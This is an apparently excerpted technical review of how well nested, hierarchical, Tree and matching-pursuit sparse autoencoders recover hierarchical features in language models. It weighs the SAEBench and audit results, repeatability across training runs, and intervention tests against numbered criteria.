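The comparison across dictionary sizes is probably the best argument for using nested SAEs as tools. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and averaged the scores over three values of L0. On almost every test, the nested SAEs improved or held steady as they grew, while the flat ones often got worse. The largest nested SAE is therefore usually a safe choice, whereas an analyst using flat SAEs has to look for the size that suits each task, as Leask and colleagues advised.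 The comparison covers only scores, so it doesn't show whether the broad latents of the 4,000-latent SAE reappear in the first 4,000 latents of the largest one.

The tests come from *SAEBench* (2025), a standard suite for comparing SAEs. Its own results on Gemma 2 2B agree with the nested study's, since *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that nested SAEs were best or near-best on probing and both removal tests. This isn't an independent replication, because two of the four people behind the nested study, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, also helped design the suite. The ranking may not hold for other models. Shi and colleagues note that the tests with labelled concepts behaved differently on Pythia-160M, the smaller of the suite's two models.

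### An audit of the tests

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the SAEBench tests by scoring the same SAE several times with different random seeds, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with the right answer on synthetic data. Both removal tests failed, and Chanin advises against using either.

The synthetic data came from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true directions are known. Across 35 trained SAEs, scores from targeted probe perturbation at its standard setting of ten switched-off latents had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the SAE's directions matched the true ones. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 at the same setting, but it gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its correlation fell to −0.10 when the features fired 1.5 times as often. With 500 latents switched off on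 the original data, its correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

Chanin trained nested and BatchTopK SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens of text. At an L0 of 50, the BatchTopK SAE's score for spurious correlation removal fell by about 0.065 per billion tokens, while the nested SAE's rose by 0.005. The fall is large for this test, on which a public Gemma Scope SAE scores only 0.17. Longer training could therefore favour nested SAEs here, mostly because the BatchTopK SAE's score fell, even though its reconstruction and probing improved.

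The audit also weakens some evidence about how to design nested SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues preferred equal weights and five levels partly because of results on spurious correlation removal. The two removal tests in *Feature Hedging* may also have disagreed, which was unexplained, because they are unreliable.

Sparse probing gave better results, especially a newer version with 113 datasets. However, it doesn't test the latents' decoder directions. Shuffling those directions in a Gemma Scope SAE lowered its probing score only from 0.858 to 0.857, and an SAE with random weights still scored 0.744. Good probing results are therefore evidence that a nested SAE's latents fire at the right times, but not that their decoder directions are right.

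The audit did not include absorption, because that metric diagnoses one specific failure instead of overall quality. Shi and colleagues point out that nested SAEs still do better on absorption and on a disentanglement score that passed the audit. That score comes from RAVEL, a test that changes what the network predicts about one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and checks whether another, such as its language, stays the same. RAVEL intervenes on the language model itself, so it tests the network's computation more directly than probing does. The evidence therefore still supports nested SAEs as tools, but less strongly than the original scores suggested.

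Chanin also tested whether 34 scores could distinguish similar nested SAEs. Four variants drew between one and four random cut-offs per training step, in addition to the full dictionary, and each was trained from three random starts. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the variants. One was squared error, which was lower with fewer cut-offs in every run. On nine of the other scores, a different variant scored best from each random start. Choosing the number of levels by maximising these scores would therefore mostly be fitting noise.

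### What a low absorption score shows

A low absorption score shows that nested training protects broad latents as intended. The experiment on the word "short" indicated that Gemma uses first letters, so the nested SAE has kept a latent for a real broad feature that a flat SAE partly loses.

The absorption score is much weaker evidence about levels, since it doesn't depend on where a latent sits in the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues used all the latents of each nested SAE for these tests, so an SAE would score the same whether its "begins with S" latent came first or last. Adding 26 latents by hand to a flat SAE, one along each letter's probe direction and firing whenever the probe does, would bring its absorption score close to zero without giving it a hierarchy of scales. *C²R* also reduces absorption without any nesting.

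First letters are also a narrow sample of the features that might form a hierarchy. Each letter is a parent of many words that have little in common apart from spelling. A nested SAE could handle first letters well and still separate "scientist" from "Einstein" badly, or put the latents for both in the same group, where nesting doesn't protect the broad latent.

Evidence that the levels are real would have to come from testing the levels themselves. For example, broad latents would need to come before the narrow ones they cover even when the cut-offs move, and the early latents alone would need to preserve some of the network's behaviour. Researchers have only partly tested this, by running the prefixes on their own.

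### Each level on its own

Bussmann and colleagues compared the five nested sizes of their 36,864-latent SAE with five flat BatchTopK SAEs. The smallest prefix had 2,304 latents, and each later prefix was twice the size of the one before. They matched each flat SAE to its prefix in size and in L0, the number of active latents, which ranged from 22 to 32.

The flat SAEs explained more of the variance than the nested ones. When Bussmann and colleagues ran Gemma on the reconstructions, the flat SAEs also preserved its predictions better, but this gap narrowed as they added more groups of latents. The gap was therefore widest at the coarse end of the hierarchy, where a separately trained dictionary of 2,304 latents represented the network better, on average, than the first 2,304 latents of the nested one. Some loss is expected, because the best small sparse dictionary needn't be part of the best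 large one.

Test 4 needs a bound on how much the fine detail can change a chosen behaviour, and the comparison only begins to provide one. The published numbers are averages over ordinary text and all behaviours, with no tolerance set in advance and no search for bad cases. If the 2,304-latent prefix preserved Gemma's subject-verb agreement almost perfectly but lost most of its knowledge of people's names, that would be good evidence for a coarse level that is sufficient for grammar. A prefix that lost a little of everything would just be a worse dictionary, yet it could have the same average loss.

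### Sorting an ordinary dictionary

A nested SAE may not be necessary to get a usable small dictionary from a large one. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) compared nested training with the much simpler method of sorting an ordinary SAE's latents by importance after training and keeping the first $G$. They wanted a progressive code, one that remains useful when cut short and improves as more of it is included.

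Sorting the latents doesn't change the full SAE. Mean squared activation was the best measure of importance. For example, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens with strength 10 scores 1, while one that fires on 10% of tokens with strength 2 scores 0.4. The rarer latent comes first because it is stronger. For the same reason, a nested SAE could put a strongly represented "labrador" before "dog".

One study trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on the second layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens, and nested SAEs with levels of the same sizes. At full size, the nested SAE closely matched the ordinary one. At every smaller size, it reconstructed activations better than both the sorted SAE and the small SAEs trained separately.

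This last result conflicts with that of Bussmann and colleagues, whose flat SAEs beat the nested prefixes. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Peter and Søgaard used an early layer and a tenth of the training data. They also selected the active latents separately for each prefix, so later latents didn't reduce the number active in a prefix. I would give more weight to Bussmann and colleagues' study, which used more training data, because Peter and Søgaard's small baselines look weak. The first 16,384 latents of the sorted ordinary SAE beat an SAE trained from scratch at that size, even though the smaller SAE was trained only to reconstruct well at that size.

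The sorted SAE is the more important result for the question of levels, because the SAE is flat and yet the first quarter of its latents works as a small dictionary. This requires only that a minority of latents account for most of the reconstruction. Peter and Søgaard found roughly that, with mean squared activation falling approximately as a power law over the middle of the ranking and faster at the end. A usable prefix is therefore weak evidence for a hierarchy. Sorting does have a limit, because when cut to 16,384 latents, a sorted SAE of 32,768 did better than a sorted or nested SAE of 65,536. This is probably because splitting in the larger dictionary had divided the role of single latents among several.

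Peter and Søgaard also compared fixed cut-offs with cut-offs drawn at random during training. Fixed cut-offs produced a separate plateau in average activation for each level. Random cut-offs concentrated most of the activation in the first latents, without plateaus, and performance improved. This confirms that the visible steps in a nested SAE come from the analyst's choice of cut-offs.

In the fixed version, the latents with the most similar directions tended to be in the same level, and there was little similarity between levels. This is ambiguous evidence against the idea that later latents refine earlier ones, because an SAE that separates "dog" from "labrador" perfectly would give them perpendicular directions, just as it would for unrelated features. Finding out which latents belong together would require looking at when they fire.

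The evidence on interpretability is mixed. Peter and Søgaard had Llama 3.1 70B explain each latent and then predict its activations from the explanation. The nested SAE did worse than the ordinary one. Within the nested SAE, the mean correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.74 for the innermost level and 0.57 for the outermost. Bussmann and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, found nested latents about as interpretable as BatchTopK ones. Such scores are hard to compare between studies, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the scoring pipeline dominate their variance.

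### Gemma Scope 2 and other uses

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind trained with a nested loss, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* web page that this training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws. The technical report by McDougall and colleagues contains no comparison with flat SAEs to support this, so the release suggests that Google DeepMind has confidence in the method more than it replicates earlier results.

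Gemma Scope 2 may not have fixed levels either. To Chanin's knowledge, its training draws random cut-offs evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a cut-off is as likely to fall between 64 and 128 as between 16,384 and 32,768. McDougall and colleagues found that early latents fire more often than later ones, though not in strict order. An analyst can cut such a dictionary anywhere, but there is no basis in the SAE for choosing a particular point.

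McDougall and colleagues found a practical use for the ordering. To start training models that span several layers, they took the first latents from each layer's SAE. The early latents of different layers often represented nearly the same concept, so the researchers had to skip duplicates. This suggests that some prominent latents recur across layers, although some repetition is expected because the residual stream carries information forward from layer to layer.

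Other researchers have used nested SAEs mainly as good dictionaries. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 for all the figures in its main text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) trained nested SAEs on Pythia-70M, including separate ones for individual attention heads, and on the embedding layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* trained one on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. The paper's settings list groups of 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, which match three of the cut-offs Bussmann and colleagues chose for Gemma. These sizes were probably carried over as defaults, since two different networks are unlikely to have natural boundaries at exactly the same places.

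*AnyBottle* (2026) is the clearest case of a paper that uses a nested SAE but not its levels. It selects a small set of concepts for classifying images from an SAE with 8,192 latents in six groups. The selection procedure ignores the groups and works with any SAE that has a fixed dictionary.

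## Whether other methods find the same levels and the network uses them

A nested SAE gets its levels from a loss computed on several prefixes of its dictionary at once. Other SAEs build a tree of parent and child latents into the dictionary, or choose latents one after another. If the levels exist in the network itself, these different designs should put the same narrow latents under the same broad ones, as test 2 requires. Changing a broad latent should also affect the network in a way that its narrow latents don't explain, as test 5 requires.

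### A small dictionary inside each latent

One design starts from a theory of how language models represent categories. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build on work by Park and colleagues, who found that a category such as "dog" has two representations. One is a direction that indicates whether the text concerns a dog at all. The other is a small subspace in which each breed is one corner of a shape like a triangle or pyramid. The vector for a corgi is the sum of the two parts:

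$$v_{\text{corgi}} = v_{\text{dog}} + v_{\text{corgi}\mid\text{dog}} .$$

The dog example has the same form, with $f_1$ as the dog part and $f_2$ as whatever separates labradors from other dogs.

The hierarchical SAE copies this arrangement. Its top level is an ordinary TopK SAE that keeps 32 latents per token, and each top-level latent has a miniature SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents. When the "dog" latent fires, a learned matrix compresses the activation to four numbers (eight in the larger version). The miniature SAE then fires one sublatent, and another matrix turns the result back into a full-size vector that is added to the reconstruction. When "dog" doesn't fire, its miniature SAE doesn't run, so its "corgi" sublatent can't fire either. This is a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of many sub-networks run on any input. The loss also includes the reconstruction error from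 the top level alone, weighted by a tenth, so it resembles a two-level nested loss with a light inner weight.

Muchane and colleagues trained these SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. The version with 64 sublatents reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE that needed four times the compute. Part of this gain comes from having more active latents, since each of the 32 active top-level latents can activate one sublatent, for a total of up to 64. The hierarchical SAE also had less absorption on the first-letter test, and the absorption grew more slowly with width.

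Muchane and colleagues also tested whether latents depend on language. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. An English passage and its French translation shared about 3.8 of the eight top-level latents, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary SAE. The top-level latents seem somewhat more general, though more than half still changed with the language.

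The evidence that the sublatents form a semantic hierarchy consists of examples. A "marriage" latent has sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. An "airports" latent has one for US airports, one for the word "airport" and one for airport size. These are sensible ways to divide a topic, but they aren't the mutually exclusive values of a category that Park's theory describes. Divorce is not a kind of marriage, and an airport can be both large and American, although the design allows only one sublatent to fire at a time. The examples therefore don't confirm the theory, though it does give a reason to build this SAE.

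### Picking latents one at a time

At each step, a matching pursuit SAE subtracts the chosen latent's contribution from what is left of the activation. If the remainder is $r$ and the chosen direction is $w$, the next remainder is $r-(w\cdot r)\,w$, which is perpendicular to $w$, so each new latent describes something the previous one could not. *From Flat to Hierarchical* links this to conditional orthogonality, in which directions at different levels are perpendicular but siblings may overlap.

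Matching pursuit did worse on a synthetic tree when sibling features were more similar. The tree had 11 top-level features, three of which had three children each. When siblings had a similarity of 0 or 0.3, matching pursuit recovered every direction and strength. At 0.6 it only partly recovered the similarities, and at 0.9 it still separated the levels but lost the similarity between siblings. Nested SAEs tended to push siblings away from each other even when the true directions were perpendicular.

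Each feature's strength in the data varied at random around 1.5, which favours recovery. Suppose a labrador token is $1.6f_1+1.4f_2$. With the faithful dictionary, the loop removes $1.6f_1$, then $1.4f_2$, and nothing is left. With the absorbing dictionary, it starts with the merged latent along $f_1+f_2$, which leaves $0.1f_1-0.1f_2$. That remainder has a length of 0.14, above the stopping threshold of 0.05, so the loop continues. If both strengths were exactly 1, the absorbing dictionary would finish in one step and the faithful one would need two. Picking latents in sequence therefore doesn't prevent absorption by itself.

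*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs with about 24,000 latents, trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but did clearly worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on both absorption and splitting. Its latents also shared more information with each other, and automated explanations fitted them less well. Matching pursuit's success on synthetic data did not carry over to this model, so that success is weak evidence that matching pursuit and nested SAEs find the same levels in real networks.

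### A child that fires only with its parent

Analysts who draw trees from a finished SAE usually look for a latent that fires only when a broader one does. Cao and colleagues call this activation coverage. It is the share of the child's tokens on which the parent also fires:

$$\text{coverage}(p,c)=\frac{\text{tokens on which both } p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}}{\text{tokens on which } c \text{ fires}} .$$

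They found two ways a high score can be misleading. First, very frequent latents look like parents, as they do under masked similarity. One latent that they couldn't interpret fired on about 20% of tokens and had perfect coverage of most of the narrower latents that they could interpret. Second, a rarer parent can fire weakly on unrelated text. A latent for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" had three children with high coverage, two for particular kinds of time expression and one that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". Nested SAEs have the same problem. In one, a parent covered more than 98% of the tokens of both a related latent and an unrelated one.

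Dorrell found that latents became each other's parents on French Wikipedia because the text had changed. Here false parents appear even without a change of text, so the large trees that researchers have drawn from co-firing probably contain some unrelated pairs.

Cao and colleagues add a reconstruction condition, which asks whether the parent's direction helps to rebuild the child's concept. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires and treat its direction, $w_c^{*}$, as the child's true concept. The score is

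$$S(p,c)=\min\big(w_c^{*}\cdot w_c,\; w_c^{*}\cdot w_p\big),$$

where $w_c$ and $w_p$ are the decoder directions of child and parent. The time latent scores well with its two real children and badly with the political one. The condition isn't enough alone, either. For a latent that fires on "Monday", a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" fits the probe better than the time latent does. Coverage is what identifies the time latent as the parent.

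The Tree SAE builds the first condition into the dictionary. Every latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a nested SAE. Every few thousand steps, training reassigns latents that have stopped firing to parents whose tokens still have a large total error. Halfway through training, latents that are still dead leave the tree and can fire freely.

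Cao and colleagues took 100 fairly frequent latents from each SAE and looked for their children. They counted a pair as a hierarchy if parent and child were both among the five latents closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than nested, matching pursuit or TopK SAEs, but the assigned tree was only slightly better at finding them than a search based on firing. The Tree SAE roughly matched the nested SAE on absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed activations better.

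The comparison favours the Tree SAE in some respects, because Cao and colleagues tried four versions of the firing-based search and used the one that worked best on Tree SAEs for every design. The score also depends on how the probe represents the child. In the dog example, a least-squares probe trained to separate labradors from poodles and everything else points exactly along $f_2$, because $f_1$ is present on every dog. The faithful dog latent is perpendicular to that probe, so it scores zero. If the average labrador activation is used as the child's direction instead, both latents score 0.71. A perfect example of Park's geometry could therefore pass or fail depending on how the analyst finds $w_c^{*}$.

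Cao and colleagues also prove that their loss favours parents that point towards the child's concept, but the proof covers only tokens that have this concept. On those tokens, the loss is lowest when the parent takes over the child's direction completely, leaving the child with nothing to add. A real parent has several children and can't do this for all of them, but it can still lean towards the most common one, which is hedging.

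### Do the designs agree on parents and children?

As far as the published comparisons show, nobody has checked whether these designs find the same parents and children. Cao and colleagues counted the pairs in each SAE, but two SAEs could have equally many good pairs and still group different things. Similar absorption scores don't show that two SAEs have the same hierarchy either, because a "begins with S" latent can be complete in both while the latents around it differ.

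The designs record family relations in different ways, which makes a comparison harder.

| Design | What links a child to a parent | Can a child fire without its parent? |
|---|---|---|
| Nested SAE | Nothing; the analyst infers links afterwards | Yes |
| Matching pursuit SAE | Nothing, though broad latents tend to come early | Yes |
| Hierarchical SAE | Each sublatent belongs permanently to one latent | No |
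| Tree SAE | An assignment that can change during training | No, except for latents freed from the tree |

The published SAEs also come from different networks and layers, so their trees can't be compared directly. A proper comparison would train all the designs on the same activations, match latents by when they fire, and count how often two designs give the same child the same parent. That count has to be compared with chance, because two methods that both favoured very frequent parents would often agree without having found anything about the network. A better baseline would replace each parent with another latent that fires equally often.

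Even good agreement among these designs would be modest evidence, because they share the squared-error objective. The hierarchical, nested and Tree SAEs also share a loss term that trains the broad latents to reconstruct the activation on their own.

Whether a concept appears split can depend on the method. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that ordinary SAEs trained on embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one space, tend to learn separate latents for images and for text. Matching pursuit found many latents that respond to both. An analyst using ordinary SAEs would see a concept split by the kind of input, while one using matching pursuit might see a single concept in the same model.

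### Training the same design again

Test 2 also requires the same levels to appear when only the random start changes. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this consistency should be a standard measure of SAE quality. They pair the latents of two runs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, and average the absolute cosine similarity between the paired decoder directions. A score of 1 means the two runs learned the same directions. The table shows each design's best score across the sparsity settings they tried.

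| SAE | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Nested BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| ReLU with the ordinary penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Nested SAEs were less repeatable than flat BatchTopK SAEs on both networks. We might have expected them to be more repeatable if the nested loss had steered training towards a hierarchy already present in the network.

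The scores compare directions and ignore position, so a latent in the first level of one run and the last level of another would still count as a perfect match. They also average over the whole dictionary, which may hide better agreement among the early latents. In a TopK SAE on Pythia, paired latents that fired less than about twice per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, while the most frequent ones reached 0.96. The broad early latents of a nested SAE fire often, so they may repeat well while the later ones lower the average. In the ordered SAEs of Wang and colleagues, early latents did match better than late ones. A separate score for each level would show whether the same is true of nested SAEs.

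Low consistency between runs also doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. Song and colleagues made synthetic data with 80 true features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The SAEs scored 0.95 when matched to the true features but only 0.77 when matched to each other. Because there are more latents than features, several latents can represent the same feature about equally well, and each run ends up with a different selection.

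Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem that only one dictionary can reconstruct the data exactly if the data contain enough different combinations of features and any two sparse combinations give different activations. This explains why TopK SAEs do well on data whose features occur independently. A strict hierarchy removes some combinations, since no labrador occurs without a dog. In the dog example, the faithful and absorbing dictionaries both reconstruct every token exactly with at most two latents. The guarantee is therefore weakest for parents and children, the features that matter for levels.

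*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also points out that training a nested SAE doesn't ensure that the same important latents appear each time. Its method tries to build a stable set, starting from a public nested SAE for Gemma 2 2B. It scores each latent in the smallest level by how strongly it affects the network's next-token loss. The score is the latent's activation times the slope of the loss along its decoder direction. The method then keeps the fewest latents that account for 90% of the total score, copies their encoder directions into a new SAE, freezes them, and trains everything else from scratch.

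After seven rounds, 197 latents appeared in both of the last two selections. Many latents in each selection were new, even though those selected earlier started with an advantage. In shorter, four-round trials, few latents carried over with sparsity targets of 20 to 80 active latents per token, and many more did with targets of 160 or 320. Most uses of SAEs are nearer the lower range.

This turnover is evidence that the important coarse latents aren't fixed, but the method wasn't designed to measure that. A latent just below the 90% cut-off in one round could be just above it in the next. Each round also keeps only the direction a latent detects and resets its threshold and decoder direction. The 197 survivors aren't independent rediscoveries, because the method copied them from run to run. A control SAE with 197 random frozen directions soon stopped using them, so the distilled directions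 are useful. Testing whether a fresh run would find the distilled directions requires runs that share nothing.

On the whole, nested SAEs do poorly on test 2 at the level of whole dictionaries. There is no direct result on whether narrow latents keep the same parents, which is the most important part of the test.

### Training on what the network predicts

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) trains SAEs to preserve the network's predictions. The SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, and the rest of the frozen network runs on it. The loss is the usual sparsity penalty plus the KL divergence, which measures how far the resulting output distribution is from the original one. A second version also penalises changes to the activations in later layers.

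The three SAEs below come from layer 6 of GPT-2 small and preserve its predictions about equally well.

| Training | Active latents per token | Latents that fire at all | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve the predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents for the same result. It also appeared to split features more. Braun and colleagues measured how similar each latent was to its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, since the fragments of a split latent tend to point in similar directions. The average similarity was 0.17 higher in the ordinary SAE than in the one trained only on predictions, and 0.04 higher than in the version that also matched later activations. The number of live latents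 didn't explain the difference.

Some of the fine detail in an ordinary dictionary therefore has little effect on the network's predictions. This fits the same group's earlier finding that hundreds of latents had clustered around a direction with almost no influence on the output. It also weakens the idea that each finer level of a dictionary describes the network's computation at higher resolution, because the added detail could be detail the network doesn't use. The 0.04 difference is small, however, so much of the splitting remains when the SAE also has to preserve the later layers' activations.

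Changing the reconstruction target doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. In the dog example, the absorbing dictionary reconstructs every token exactly, so it doesn't change the network's predictions, and it still has the lower sparsity penalty. End-to-end training would therefore favour it, as ordinary SAE training does. Nearest-neighbour similarity can't distinguish absorption from splitting, since both produce latents with overlapping directions.

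End-to-end training also has a weakness that matters for test 5. The SAE trained only on predictions left much larger errors in the activations of later layers than the ordinary SAE did, so the network may have reached the same answer through different computations. Braun and colleagues added the second loss to discourage this, and with it the errors in later layers were very close to the ordinary SAE's. They also report that the latents of the prediction-only version aren't robust across random seeds, so training on behaviour doesn't guarantee a unique list of features.

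This approach is nevertheless the closest SAE counterpart to the physicist's practice of keeping whatever matters at large distances. A nested SAE with an end-to-end loss at every prefix would have to preserve the network's predictions with its first few thousand latents, and preserve them better as each later group is added. Its levels would therefore at least reflect the network's behaviour. They would still need to be checked against the worst cases in test 4, because the KL divergence is an average over ordinary text.

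### Nesting by the number of active latents

"Coarse" can also mean that one input is described with few latents, whatever the size of the dictionary. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained an SAE to minimize the summed error of reconstructing CLIP embeddings from its strongest latent, its two strongest, its four strongest and so on. Each reconstruction can draw on the full dictionary and includes every latent used in the smaller ones.

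These levels depend on the image. In a close-up of a dog, the "dog" latent might be the strongest and so part of the coarsest description, while in a beach scene with a dog in the distance, it might rank fiftieth. A latent therefore has no fixed level, and there is no reason to expect the fortieth latent to be a child of the third. Latents have no fixed level in matching pursuit either, because it can choose them in a different order for every input. Both methods can give an analyst a good short summary of one input, but neither provides a list of broad and narrow concepts.

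The most detailed level isn't very sparse, either. With a dictionary eight times as wide as the embedding, about 17% or 25% of the latents were active, depending on how much weight the loss gave to short descriptions. That is 1.4 to 2 active latents per embedding dimension. The SAE left less than 1% of the variance unexplained. Zaigrajew and colleagues verified over 120 concepts across images and text, and used interventions on concepts to study gender bias in a classifier of celebrity photographs. So a nested SAE can be a practical tool outside language models, but the CLIP result doesn't replicate the levels found in Gemma, because the levels here mean something different.

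### Known categories and untrained networks

Comparing a tree with an outside list of categories could show whether it is right or merely plausible. The evidence so far doesn't test this. *Peeling the Matryoshka* found that prefixes track depth in a taxonomy, but in embeddings from a network trained with a nested loss. Peng and colleagues found single latents that detect cities, species and word prefixes at several levels, but detecting both "mammal" and "dog" doesn't show that an SAE places "dog" under "mammal". Muchane and colleagues and Cao and colleagues illustrate their trees with selected latents, such as company names separating from a more general group, but don't score the links against known categories.

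The result would depend on the choice of list. One top-level latent in the hierarchical SAE responds to the Bay Area and has a sublatent for Stanford. This link would be wrong in a taxonomy of kinds, since Stanford isn't a kind of Bay Area, but correct on a map. The marriage latent groups things by topic, which fits neither a taxonomy nor a map. A fair test would have to fix the relation in advance and check how often the SAE's links follow it, compared with links to equally frequent latents chosen at random.

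Another check is to train an SAE on an untrained network. The network has learned nothing, so any hierarchy the SAE finds must come from the text, the network's fixed structure or the SAE itself. Bricken and colleagues ran a control of this kind with shuffled weights, but they looked at individual latents, not the links between them. Muchane and colleagues cite a study by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, as a reason to distrust automated interpretability scores, especially for abstract latents. If latents from a random network can score well, a tree of high-scoring latents isn't enough to show learned structure.

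The control is most important for the designs with built-in trees. A hierarchical SAE trained on noise would still have a parent for every sublatent, and every child would still have perfect coverage. The main experiments with hierarchical and Tree SAEs use trained networks, so we don't know how coherent the trees would be on an untrained one. Cao and colleagues' pair score could measure this. If a random network gave nearly as many passing pairs as GPT-2, the pairs would mostly reflect the text and the training objective. A large gap would show that learning contributes to the hierarchy, but not that the network uses it.

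### Switching off a broad latent

Test 5 needs an experiment that changes a broad feature without changing the narrow ones. The designs differ in what happens when an analyst switches off the broad latent, for example by turning off "dog" on a labrador token whose activation is $f_1+f_2$.

| Dictionary | What remains of the activation |
|---|---|
| Faithful, with separate latents for $f_1$ and $f_2$ | $f_2$ |
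| Absorbing, with the dog latent silent on labradors | $f_1+f_2$ |
| Hierarchical or Tree SAE, if the gate also closes | 0 |

The same instruction removes the parent in one dictionary, nothing in the absorbing dictionary, and the parent with all its children in the gated one. An analyst who compared the effects would be measuring differences between the dictionary designs. With the absorbing dictionary, the analyst might even conclude that the network doesn't use "dog" on labrador tokens. For a gated dictionary, the analyst can hold the children at their original strengths and subtract only the parent's contribution. For an absorbing one, the analyst also has to remove the parent's direction from the child's contribution, as Chanin and colleagues did for the letter S in "short".

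The experiment on "short" is still the clearest case of a network using a broad feature when a narrow one is also present. But it covers only spelling, in a task that asks for a word's first letter, and it didn't involve the levels of a nested SAE. The scores for removing concepts from Gemma are too unreliable to supply the missing evidence, and Zhang and colleagues' steering experiment in Pythia couldn't separate parent from child. Attribution scores, which selected the 197 distilled latents, estimate how much each latent matters to the next token, but a broad latent could score highly because its direction overlaps with those of its children.

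A direct test would remove a broad latent's contribution, then remove those of its narrow counterparts, and compare the effects across the whole family. No published experiment on these designs has done this. The edits would have to be equal in size, because a larger change to an activation usually has a larger effect whatever its direction. Each broad latent would also need several narrow counterparts, as in the scientist example.

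The other half of test 5 is to check whether the coarse latents at one layer predict the coarse latents at a later layer as well as the full dictionary does. Braun and colleagues measured how closely later activations match the originals after an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at an earlier layer. Their method covers most of what this test needs, but they applied it to complete flat dictionaries. Applying it to each prefix of a nested SAE would show how far through the network a coarse description stays accurate despite the missing detail.
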